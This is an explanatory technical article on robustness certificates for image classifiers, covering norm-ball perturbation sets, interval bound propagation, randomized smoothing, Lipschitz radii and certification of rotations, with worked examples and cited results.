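# Robustness certificates and the choice of perturbations they cover

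## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every input in a stated set around one particular input. The idea grew out of neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's answer. An attacker can usually make an image classifier fail by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many training methods to defend against these examples, but stronger attacks later broke most of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A certificate guarantees that no attack can change the model's output within the set it covers.

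A classifier that reads handwritten digits might take as input a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For a picture x, the classifier gives an answer f(x), which is "eight" if x is a clear picture of an eight. If every pixel in that picture moves up or down by at most 0.1, the altered picture x′ looks like the same eight with some grain on it, and f(x′) should also be "eight". Checking one x′ takes one run of the network, but checking every x′ this way is infeasible, because there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures to try even if each pixel could only move up or down by exactly 0.1.

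### The perturbation set

A perturbation family is a kind of change to an input, such as rotating it, adding noise or replacing words with synonyms. Setting a maximum size for the change defines a perturbation set, S(x), which contains every input that changes up to that size can produce from x. For the eight, S(x) contains every picture that differs from x by at most 0.1 at each pixel.

Most certificates measure size with a norm, a formula that turns a whole change into one number. Suppose a change raises one pixel by 0.1, lowers another by 0.2 and leaves the rest alone. The usual norms give it these sizes:

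- ℓ∞, the largest change to any pixel: 0.2
- ℓ1, the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.3
- ℓ2, the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of squares: about 0.22
- ℓ0, the number of changed pixels: 2 (strictly speaking not a norm, but the name has stuck)

All inputs within a distance ε of x form a norm ball. For a picture with only two pixels, the ball is a square for ℓ∞, a circle for ℓ2 and a diamond for ℓ1 (Li, Xie and Li, *SoK*, 2020). On real images, the norms permit very different changes. Cohen and colleagues note that, with brightness divided into 255 steps, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every pixel to change at once, but none by more than 8 steps.

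The definition does not require a norm. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems in which S(x) contains views of an object from slightly different camera positions, digits that a generative model has slanted, or a box around the numerical encodings of reworded sentences.

### The claim and its parts

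With S(x) in hand, the certificate is one line:

**for all x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x)**

A robustness certificate has four parts: the model f, the set S(x), the property proved, and the confidence of the proof. Changing any of them makes a different certificate.

The model is one particular network with one particular set of weights. If engineers retrain it or compress it, they need a new proof.

The property is usually that the model's answer stays the same. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, express it using a margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin in S(x) is above zero. The property can differ for other tasks. For an object detector in the 2026 competition, at least one predicted box must still find the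 same object. The one-line form above compares the model's outputs only with each other, so a certificate can hold for a wrong answer.

Confidence in a certificate depends first on the verification method. Li and colleagues distinguish deterministic verification, which never certifies a non-robust input, from probabilistic verification, which may do so with a small probability that the user sets in advance, such as 0.1%. They also distinguish complete methods, which fail to certify an input only when a counterexample exists, from incomplete methods, which may also fail on a robust input because they are too imprecise.

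These are properties of the mathematics, but the proof has to run on a computer. Troxell and colleagues tested leading tools on verification problems whose answers they had worked out analytically. Several tools reported counterexamples where none existed, mostly because of numerical tolerances. One popular tool had a bug, since fixed by its developers, that led it to certify networks that were not robust. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once and solved 3,164 problems. A "deterministic" certificate therefore depends on correct code and sufficiently accurate arithmetic, although errors look rare for the best tools.

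### Bound propagation

One of the two main ways to certify a network is to push the whole set of perturbed inputs through it at once. A typical network alternates between linear layers, which compute weighted sums, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use the simplest version of this method, which replaces every number passing through the network with an interval sure to contain it.

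For a linear layer, each input interval can be written as a centre and a half-width. Applying the layer's weights and offset to the input centres gives the output centres. Applying the absolute values of the weights to the input half-widths gives the output half-widths, because a weight's sign doesn't affect an interval's width. For ReLU, the output interval comes from applying ReLU to both ends of the input interval.

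A toy network takes two pixels as input, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. Its linear layer computes z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.85. ReLU(z₁) is the score for "eight" and ReLU(z₂) is the score for "two".

| Quantity | At x itself | ℓ∞ size 0.05 | ℓ∞ size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| z₁ | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| z₂ | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
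| Score for "eight" | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Score for "two" | 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Lower bound on the margin | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

At perturbation size 0.05, the score for "eight" is at least 0.2 and the score for "two" is at most 0.15. "Eight" therefore has the higher score for every picture in the set, which is a certificate. At size 0.1, the lower bound on the margin between the two scores is negative, so there is no certificate.

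The toy network is nevertheless robust at size 0.1, because its true smallest margin is 0.05. The bound of −0.15 is too low because it pairs the lowest possible score for "eight", which needs a small x₁, with the highest possible score for "two", which needs a large x₁, and no single picture has both. Interval bounds don't track how the numbers in a network depend on one another, and the lost precision accumulates from layer to layer.

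Stronger methods recover some of it by tracking linear relations between neurons instead of intervals alone, and by splitting the problem into cases, which is known as branch and bound. In the toy network, cutting the range of x₁ into five equal strips is enough. The interval bound on the margin is 0.01 in each strip, so the five certificates together cover the whole set at size 0.1. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine these two ideas and run them on graphics processors.

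Splitting can take a long time. Exact verification is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, so in practice the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The proposer of one benchmark in the 2026 competition ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six convolutional image classifiers, all of which had undergone training designed to make them certifiable. 2,994 questions were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

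The other remedy is to train networks so that the crude interval bound becomes tight, which Gowal and colleagues did by adding the bound to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the share of test images without a certified correct answer fell to 67.96%, from 78.22% in the best earlier work, at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255.

### Randomized smoothing

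The other main way avoids looking inside the network. Cohen and colleagues start from any base classifier f and build a new classifier g from it. For an input x, g(x) is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ falls independently on every pixel. Nobody can compute those frequencies exactly for a neural network, so the certificate comes from sampling:

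1. **Noise.** Make 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as the candidate, A.
2. **Vote.** Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to A.
3. **Confidence bounds.** From the count, compute a number pA that the true frequency of A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. Set pB = 1 − pA, an upper bound on the frequency of any other class. If pA is not above one half, abstain.
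4. **Radius.** Compute r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve: Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326, because 99% of the curve lies below 2.326 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is

r = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

So g returns A for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than 1.16, the certified radius. This guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence over the random sampling, which makes smoothing a probabilistic method.

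The formula comes from a worst-case argument. From the sampling, we know only that f returns A on at least 99% of noisy copies of x. Moving x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all classifiers consistent with the 99%, the one that loses the most votes for A has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the frequency of A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change and Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given position. With σ = 0.5, a move of length 1.0 lowers the frequency from 0.99 to about 0.63, which is still a majority. The guarantee ends at a length of about 1.16, where the frequency reaches one half.

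The noise is far larger than the changes it guards against. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical noise pattern at σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, and a deliberate change of length 1 barely shifts the cloud of noisy images. Because f has to recognise very grainy pictures, Cohen and colleagues train it on noisy images.

They also prove that the radius is tight: the class frequencies alone are not enough to certify any set that contains the certified ℓ2 ball and more. Gaussian noise therefore determines the shape of S(x) as well as its size. Other types of noise give other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) lists work that certifies ℓ1 balls with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and ℓ0 sets with discrete noise. One can also add noise to the parameter of a transformation,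 such as an angle.

Smoothing certifies only the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. A system in use will approximate g with far fewer than 100,000 noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can bring the vote close to a tie and make this approximation abstain often, which leaves the user without an answer even though the certificate remains true.

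### Certified accuracy

A certificate applies to one input. To describe a whole model, researchers report its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate over S(x). Certified accuracy excludes certificates for wrong answers, which researchers can identify because the right answers for the test set are known.

Certified accuracy depends on both the model and the set of perturbations. Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier with noise level σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 57% of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 37% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. Beyond a radius of about 1.9, its certified accuracy has to be zero, because even 100,000 unanimous votes cannot support a larger radius at that noise level. (The paper's summary table lists 19% at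 radius 2.0 beside σ = 0.5, but the paper's own formula rules this out, so the entry probably belongs to a classifier with more noise.) These numbers give no certified accuracy for the set of all rotations up to ten degrees, which would require separate certificates.

Published comparisons of perturbation sets often change the model as well as the set. In the 2026 competition report, one convolutional design has a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 66.04% at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255. These figures come from two networks trained separately, one for each size, with ordinary accuracies of 83.54% and 57.19%. The drop in certified accuracy therefore reflects both a larger perturbation set and a weaker classifier.

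### Why surviving attacks is not enough

The older way to measure robustness is to attack the model and count how often the attack fails. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which changes the picture step by step in the direction that most increases the model's loss and moves it back into S(x) whenever it leaves. Gowal and colleagues show that this attack can miss pictures the model misclassifies. For a small network and a picture of an eight, with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, they ran 200 steps of the attack from ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst picture the attack found as an "eight". Exhaustive search then found another picture in the same set that the network classified as a "two".

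A certificate covers every member of S(x), whereas an attack tests only some of them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the difference as ruling out a family of attacks instead of a single attack. Accuracy under attack overstates robustness because a better attack may exist, while certified accuracy tends to understate it because the proof method may be too loose, as in the toy network at size 0.1. If the proofs are sound, the true robust accuracy for a given set lies between the two.

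The certificate covers only the pictures in S(x). Shifting the eight one pixel to the left changes some pixels where the white stroke met the black background by nearly 1, almost ten times the limit of 0.1. The shifted picture is therefore outside S(x), although most people would not notice the shift. The certificate provides no evidence about whether the network classifies it correctly.

What a certificate guarantees depends on S(x), and researchers disagree about what S(x) should contain. Some defend small changes measured by a norm. Others would certify named transformations such as rotation, start from what an attacker can do, or learn the family of changes from data. Some critics argue that no fixed set makes a system secure.

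## The case for certifying small changes measured by a norm

Norm balls are the most common choice of perturbation set, and the main argument for them is that a model should at least withstand changes too small to see. An image classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise has failed at something much easier than coping with fog, a new camera angle or a determined attacker. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call resistance to such changes a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. A model that meets this requirement may still be unsafe.

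Mangal and colleagues also think these failures reveal what a model has learned. In their thought experiment, a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. Tennis balls often appear beside dogs in the training photographs, but no person would use one to tell the two animals apart. A model has a similar fault if its answer flips because of a meaningless pattern of grain. If this is right, small norm balls are worth certifying even where no attacker is likely.

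### What norms make easy

A norm ball has an exact definition. To check whether an altered picture x′ belongs to S(x), one subtracts x and compares the norm of the difference with the ball's radius. This requires no human judge or second model, whereas a set such as "all pictures that look the same to a person" would require one or the other.

The definition also doesn't depend on any method of attack, so a certificate holds against every attack within the ball, including those nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues see this as the way to end the cycle of new attacks and new defenses.

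Standard norms and perturbation sizes let researchers compare their results, and there is a public leaderboard for certified models. These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because methods tested with the same norm and size may not have been tuned equally well. Methods that train networks for certification have settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report a single setting. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method across the whole trade-off. They found that most methods performed better than their published results, and that recent progress was smaller than papers had claimed.

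Finally, norms make certification tractable. Besides bound propagation and randomized smoothing, a third method uses a network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin m, and the margin has Lipschitz constant K. Moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most K × r, so no change shorter than m/K can close the gap, and m/K is a certified radius.

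The toy network from the previous section shows how this works. It takes two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and prefers "eight" to "two" by a margin of 0.25. Using ℓ2 lengths:

1. **Linear layer.** A change of a in x₁ and b in x₂ changes the layer's outputs by a − b and a + b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), the layer stretches every change by √2.
2. **ReLU.** Replacing negative numbers with zero never makes a change longer.
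3. **Margin.** Subtracting one score from the other multiplies the length by at most √2.

The constants multiply to K = 2, so the certified radius is 0.25/2 = 0.125. This radius is exact, because raising x₂ by 0.125 makes the two scores equal. In a deep network, the product of the layers' constants is usually far too large, which makes the certified radius far too small, so engineers have to design the network to keep the product tight.

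### Objections and replies

Mangal and colleagues dispute some researchers' expectation that larger models and more data will solve the problem without certificates. They argue that training data consist of natural inputs, while adversarial examples lie where natural inputs hardly ever fall, so more data may not help there. They add that the largest models of 2023 still had adversarial examples.

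A harder objection is that real attackers have no reason to stay inside a norm ball. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put stickers on the sign. Critics say the norm-ball attacker is too weak in this respect but also too strong, since changing every pixel at will requires complete control over the model's input. The excess strength may reduce accuracy, but it does little harm to a guarantee, because a certificate against a stronger attacker also covers a weaker one. The weakness is more serious, and proponents of the "minimal requirement" argument accept that norm balls leave out many attacks. They claim only that a model should at least resist the ones norm balls contain.

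Mangal and colleagues go further and call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. One number, the angle, describes each rotation of a picture. Limiting the angle to ten degrees either way therefore gives a one-dimensional norm ball, even though the rotated pictures do not form a norm ball in pixel space. The same approach works for other changes that have a few numerical parameters.

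This is correct as mathematics, but it proves less than the word "bedrock" suggests. A certificate for a ball of angles needs a new proof, which has to track how rotation changes the image and how those changes affect the network's output. A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't help with that proof. The argument supports using norms to measure the size of any kind of change, but leaves open whether pixel changes are the ones to certify. Mangal and colleagues also cite evidence that training for ℓp robustness improves robustness to other changes, and *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) later reported some carry-over of this kind.

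Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify the set of all pictures that mean the same thing, even though this is the set people want a certificate to cover. A second neural network could be used to decide whether two pictures are similar, but the certificate would then depend on that network's output, and an attacker might find a picture that both the network and the classifier get wrong.

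Another worry is that certificates are local. Each one covers the surroundings of a single test picture, whereas users care about pictures the model hasn't seen. Mangal and colleagues close part of this gap with a theorem that has two conditions:

- Natural inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart.
- No change of size ε or less alters the true label of a natural input.

Under these conditions, a model's certified accuracy on natural inputs is a lower bound on its accuracy after any attacker has changed each input by up to ε. This is because if the model classifies x correctly and has a certificate there, it gives the same answer for the attacked input x′, and by the second condition that answer is still correct.

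Researchers can only estimate certified accuracy from a test set, which adds sampling error. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such errors, gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 test images and about 5.5 points for 500, a common sample size for smoothing on ImageNet. The theorem also assumes that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test set. Its second condition can be disputed too, since some norm balls may contain changes that alter the right answer.

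A system can also certify each input as it arrives and refuse to answer when the certificate fails. An attacker may have altered the picture it receives, and it does not have the original. But if the model gives one answer everywhere within ε of the received picture, and the attacker moved the original by at most ε, then the attack has not changed the answer. Attackers can still make the system refuse to answer, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. The check also has to be fast, which favours Lipschitz certificates, because engineers can compute K once, before the system goes into use.

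Certifiable networks usually classify ordinary pictures less accurately than standard ones. Mangal and colleagues argue that this trade-off isn't theoretically necessary. If classes are at least 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at size ε. They also cite a proof by Leino that, for such data, there is a function whose Lipschitz radius m/K at every point equals the true distance to the nearest change of answer. The low-compute test based on this radius would be exact for that function. However, the proof doesn't provide a way to train the function, and approximating it with a standard network takes more capacity than robustness alone requires.

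Limited capacity was an obstacle in 2023, when most Lipschitz-based systems had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. They used orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every change, and replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the image. They had proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. Their results kept improving as the networks grew, which supports the optimism of Mangal and colleagues, though certified accuracy is still well below ordinary accuracy.

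The contest between attackers and defenders can also extend to the software that computes certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes flaws in a Lipschitz certifier that Leino and colleagues had published earlier. One bug could make the computed K far too small, and so the radius m/K far too large. At a perturbation size of 1.58, the investigators found adversarial examples for 8,682 test points that the certifier had declared robust. Although the mathematical guarantee was sound, someone could use such a bug to publish a model with a false certificate.

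### Where the usual sizes come from

A minimal robustness requirement must specify the largest change it covers. The customary ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. A common ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

The two ℓ∞ sizes spread through adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst changes an attack can find. Madry and colleagues used both in their 2018 paper on the method, and many later papers kept them. The ℓ2 size is one of the round numbers (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0) at which smoothing papers report results. By 2024, Jiang and colleagues were using both 8/255 and 0.5 as ordinary settings for CIFAR-10. Researchers keep these sizes largely out of habit and to make results comparable, which doesn't show that the sizes are right.

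Mangal and colleagues write that norm balls were originally kept small so that the changes would be imperceptible. They say that people often cannot detect changes this small, but cite no measurement of human vision. Anderson and colleagues equate an imperceptible change with a very small ε. Both papers assume the link between norm and perception without testing it.

The norm of a change is only loosely linked to whether people notice it. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range and could plausibly go unnoticed in a photograph. On MNIST, a change of 0.3 is 30% of the range, enough to turn a black background visibly dark grey. The digit usually remains readable, and because nearly all pixels are close to black or white, rounding each one to the nearer extreme would undo most of the change. Since the change is visible, the case for using 0.3 has to be that such a change doesn't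 alter the correct label.

A change with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 could alter all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about two brightness steps out of 255, or a single value by half its range. The customary sizes for different norms also don't match. Changing every colour value by the customary 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 length of 0.5.

### How the noise determines the norm

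In randomized smoothing, the noise largely determines which norm the certificate uses. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, worked out which noise suits which norm. The simplest case is uniform noise, which changes each pixel's value by a random amount between −λ and λ, with every amount equally likely. For a picture x with two pixels, the noisy copies fill a square centred on x with sides of length 2λ. With more pixels, they fill a higher-dimensional cube.

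If an attacker changes x by v, the cube shifts by v. Noisy copies in the overlap between the old cube and the new one receive the same class as before, so only the part outside the overlap can cost votes. Moving pixel i by vᵢ pushes a share |vᵢ|/2λ of the cube out of its old position. Adding up the pixels, the share outside the overlap is at most ‖v‖₁/2λ, where ‖v‖₁ is the ℓ1 size of the change. If the winning class had a vote share of ρ, it keeps its majority as long as

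‖v‖₁ < 2λ(ρ − ½).

With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the certified ℓ1 radius is 0.4. If an attacker moves one pixel by 0.1 and another by 0.2, the total change is 0.3, which is within the radius. The overlap is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the square, so the winning class loses at most 28 percentage points of its 90% and keeps a majority of at least 62%.

Gaussian noise produces ℓ2 balls because its distribution is the same in every direction. Shifting an image by a given Euclidean length reduces the overlap between the original and shifted noise distributions by the same amount, whether the shift affects one pixel or thousands. When the noise is drawn uniformly from a cube, the overlap also depends on the shift's direction. Spreading a shift of fixed ℓ2 length over more pixels raises its ℓ1 size and reduces the overlap.

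Yang and colleagues show that the best noise has the same shape as the ball it certifies for ℓ2, but not in general. Among shapes of equal volume, they look for the one that keeps the most overlap with its original position when an attacker shifts it in the worst allowed direction. This is a Wulff crystal, a shape that physicists have used since 1901 to describe how crystals minimise their surface energy. For the diamond-shaped ℓ1 ball it is a cube, which explains the success of uniform noise. For ℓ∞ it is a complicated solid, hard to sample from. In high dimensions a sphere does nearly as well, and in their experiments round noise beat cubes and diamonds for ℓ∞ too.

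The theorem applies to inputs on which the vote is nearly tied, and a different noise can be better when the vote is clear. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a vote share of 75%, uniform noise certifies an ℓ1 radius of 0.43 and Gaussian noise 0.34. At 99%, uniform noise certifies 0.85 and Gaussian noise 1.16. But across whole test sets, uniform noise gave the best ℓ1 results. The table shows Yang and colleagues' certified accuracies beside those for Laplace noise, the previous best, whose cloud has the same diamond shape as the ℓ1 ball.

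| Data and noise | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | ℓ1 radius 1.0 | ℓ1 radius 2.0 | ℓ1 radius 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, changing the noise more than doubled certified accuracy. The choice of noise can therefore determine the norm, even though researchers usually choose the norm first. A researcher who picks Gaussian noise because it is familiar has also picked ℓ2, whether or not ℓ2 describes the changes that matter.

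### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen and colleagues set a new state of the art for ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 by tuning existing methods better. In their comparison, the advances claimed in earlier papers shrank most at larger perturbation sizes. They also found that no training method is best in every setting. SABR generally does best when ordinary accuracy is the priority, while MTL-IBP gives stronger certificates.

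*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for ℓ2. Papers on the two methods often use different radii, which makes the methods hard to compare directly. Mangal and colleagues track the progress of Lipschitz networks at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, while smoothing papers commonly use radii up to 1.0 and beyond.

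Hu and colleagues report gains of up to 8% on ImageNet over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, with certificates that do not depend on random sampling. They also report the best results so far on CIFAR-10.

Many smoothing systems now pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before giving it to an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method it tested. The drawback is that these systems require a lot of computation. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, and certification takes 10,000 noisy copies of each picture.

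ℓ∞ certificates on ImageNet remain very small. The leading smoothing approach converts ℓ2 radii from Gaussian noise, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes the small results to theoretical limits. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, which means that this ℓ∞ ball contains no other picture that such a file could hold.

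## The case for certifying named transformations such as rotation

The argument for certifying named transformations is that a vision system is bound to encounter them even without an attacker, as when a camera tilts, daylight fades or a lens blurs. Balunović, Baader and colleagues made this case for safety-critical systems in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), when most certification methods covered only pixel changes measured by a norm.

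A semantic transformation is a change with a few meaningful parameters, such as the angle of a rotation or the constant added to every pixel to change brightness.

### Few parameters, many pixels

Suppose a "1" is a white stroke, two pixels wide and twenty tall, in the middle of a black picture of 28 by 28 pixels. Rotating it by ten degrees moves the top of the stroke sideways by more than a pixel and a half, so some white pixels turn black and some black ones turn white. Dimming a photograph changes every pixel, but by a smaller amount. The table compares these changes with the limits that researchers commonly certify.

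| Picture and change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Common limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "1", rotated by 10° | 1.0 | 5.2 | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, every value lowered by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 | ℓ∞ 0.03, ℓ2 0.5 |
| ImageNet photograph, every value lowered by 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.8 | ℓ2 1.0 |

The usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 contains rotations of the "1" only up to about 1.8 degrees. Including the ten-degree rotation requires a radius of 1, and that ball contains every possible picture of this size. The ℓ2 ball of radius 5.2 also contains a "7", because attaching a white bar, two pixels by ten, to the top of the stroke makes one at a distance of only 4.5. A network that reads both digits correctly therefore cannot have a certificate for this ball. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a ball large enough to contain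 the transformed pictures ignores the constraints that define the transformation, and the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything.

Ordinary networks fail on such changes. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) attacked a standard ImageNet classifier by shifting only the brightness, by up to 40% of the full range. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 18.4%.

Trying many angles proves nothing about the angles in between, and researchers have found two main ways to close those gaps.

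### Bounding each pixel by the angle

DeepG, built by Balunović and colleagues, adapts bound propagation to transformations. It starts from how software rotates a picture. For each pixel of the new picture, the program finds the point in the old picture that lands there. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones by distance (bilinear interpolation). Every pixel of the rotated picture is therefore a function of the angle.

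Take the top right pixel of the white stroke as the stroke tilts to the left. Its value falls almost in a straight line from 1 at zero degrees to 0 at six degrees, and stays at 0 up to ten. An interval bound would allow it any value between 0 and 1 throughout. DeepG instead bounds it from below and above by straight lines in the angle θ. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds them:

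1. **Fit.** Compute the pixel's value at a few sampled angles, and find the line that lies on or below all the samples and as close to them on average as possible. At 0, 5 and 10 degrees the values are 1, 0.17 and 0, and one such line is 0.34 − 0.034θ.
2. **Limit the rate of change.** Compute a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the pixel and the line. Here the pixel loses at most 0.17 per degree while the line loses 0.034, so the gap changes by at most about 0.13 per degree.
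3. **Correct.** Between samples the line may be too high. At six degrees it stands at 0.14, although the pixel is already black. DeepG checks the gap at the centres of many small intervals, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much worse it can be elsewhere. For intervals a tenth of a degree wide, the extra error is at most 0.007. Lowering the line by the worst violation found, plus 0.007, puts it below the pixel's value at every angle.
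4. **Propagate.** Find the upper line in the same way, repeat for every pixel, and push the lines through the network.

Linear bounds keep some of the information that interval bounds lose. As the image rotates, one pixel darkens while its neighbour on the other side of the stroke brightens, because both depend on the same angle. Interval bounds allow both pixels to be black at once, which no rotation produces. In the comparison by Li, Rimanic and colleagues, DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to ten degrees, while an interval method certified 20.2%.

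Straight lines fit a curve better over a short range, so these tools usually cut the range of angles into pieces and certify each piece. In tests by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues on MNIST rotations up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 86% of the pictures with six-degree pieces and 98% with one-degree pieces. The second figure equals the network's ordinary accuracy on those pictures, which is the highest it could reach. Using one-degree pieces raised the time per picture from 48 to 211 seconds.

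### Smoothing over the angle

Bound propagation was too slow or too loose for networks of ImageNet size. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, instead used smoothing with noise added to the transformation's parameter. Their smoothed classifier rotates the picture by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent answer. If rotating a picture twice gave exactly the same result as rotating it once by the total angle, the radius formula from ordinary smoothing would apply, with degrees in place of pixel distances. With σ = 30° and a vote share of 85%, the certified radius would be 30 × Φ⁻¹(0.85) ≈ 31 degrees.

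The proof needs a rotation by γ followed by a rotation by β to equal a single rotation by β + γ, which is false for pictures made of pixels. The same problem occurs when shifting a single row of pixels with one white dot, 0, 1, 0, 0. Shifting the dot half a pixel to the right gives 0, ½, ½, 0, because interpolation blends neighbours. Shifting it by another half gives 0, ¼, ½, ¼, whereas one shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The difference between the two results, which has an ℓ2 length of 0.61, is the interpolation error. An attacker who rotates a picture before the smoothed classifier rotates it again always introduces some interpolation error.

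Fischer and colleagues handle the error with a second layer of smoothing. They compute a number E that the ℓ2 length of the error will almost certainly not exceed. Then they use ordinary Gaussian noise on the pixels to make the inner classifier robust to any pixel change up to length E. The inner classifier then gives the same answer for the twice-rotated picture as for the picture rotated once, so the formula for angles applies again. This method takes a lot of computation. On MNIST they used 200 random angles with 10,000 noisy copies for each, or two million runs of the network per picture.

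How to compute E depends on what the certificate should guarantee, and Fischer and colleagues distinguish two guarantees.

A **distributional guarantee** is the usual certified accuracy on a test set. Researchers have the original test images, so they can bound the error for each one separately. For rotations up to 30 degrees, certified accuracy was 90% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. It was 16% on ImageNet, but searching for the attacker's worst angle there required too much computation, so Fischer and colleagues used ten random angles instead. The 16% therefore holds only against attackers who choose their angle at random.

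An **individual guarantee** means that a picture x′ received in use gets the same answer as the unseen original x. A certificate at x′ is enough for norm balls but not for rotations, because turning x′ back by the same angle does not restore x. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute the range of values each pixel could have had in any original that leads to x′, and bound the error over all those originals.

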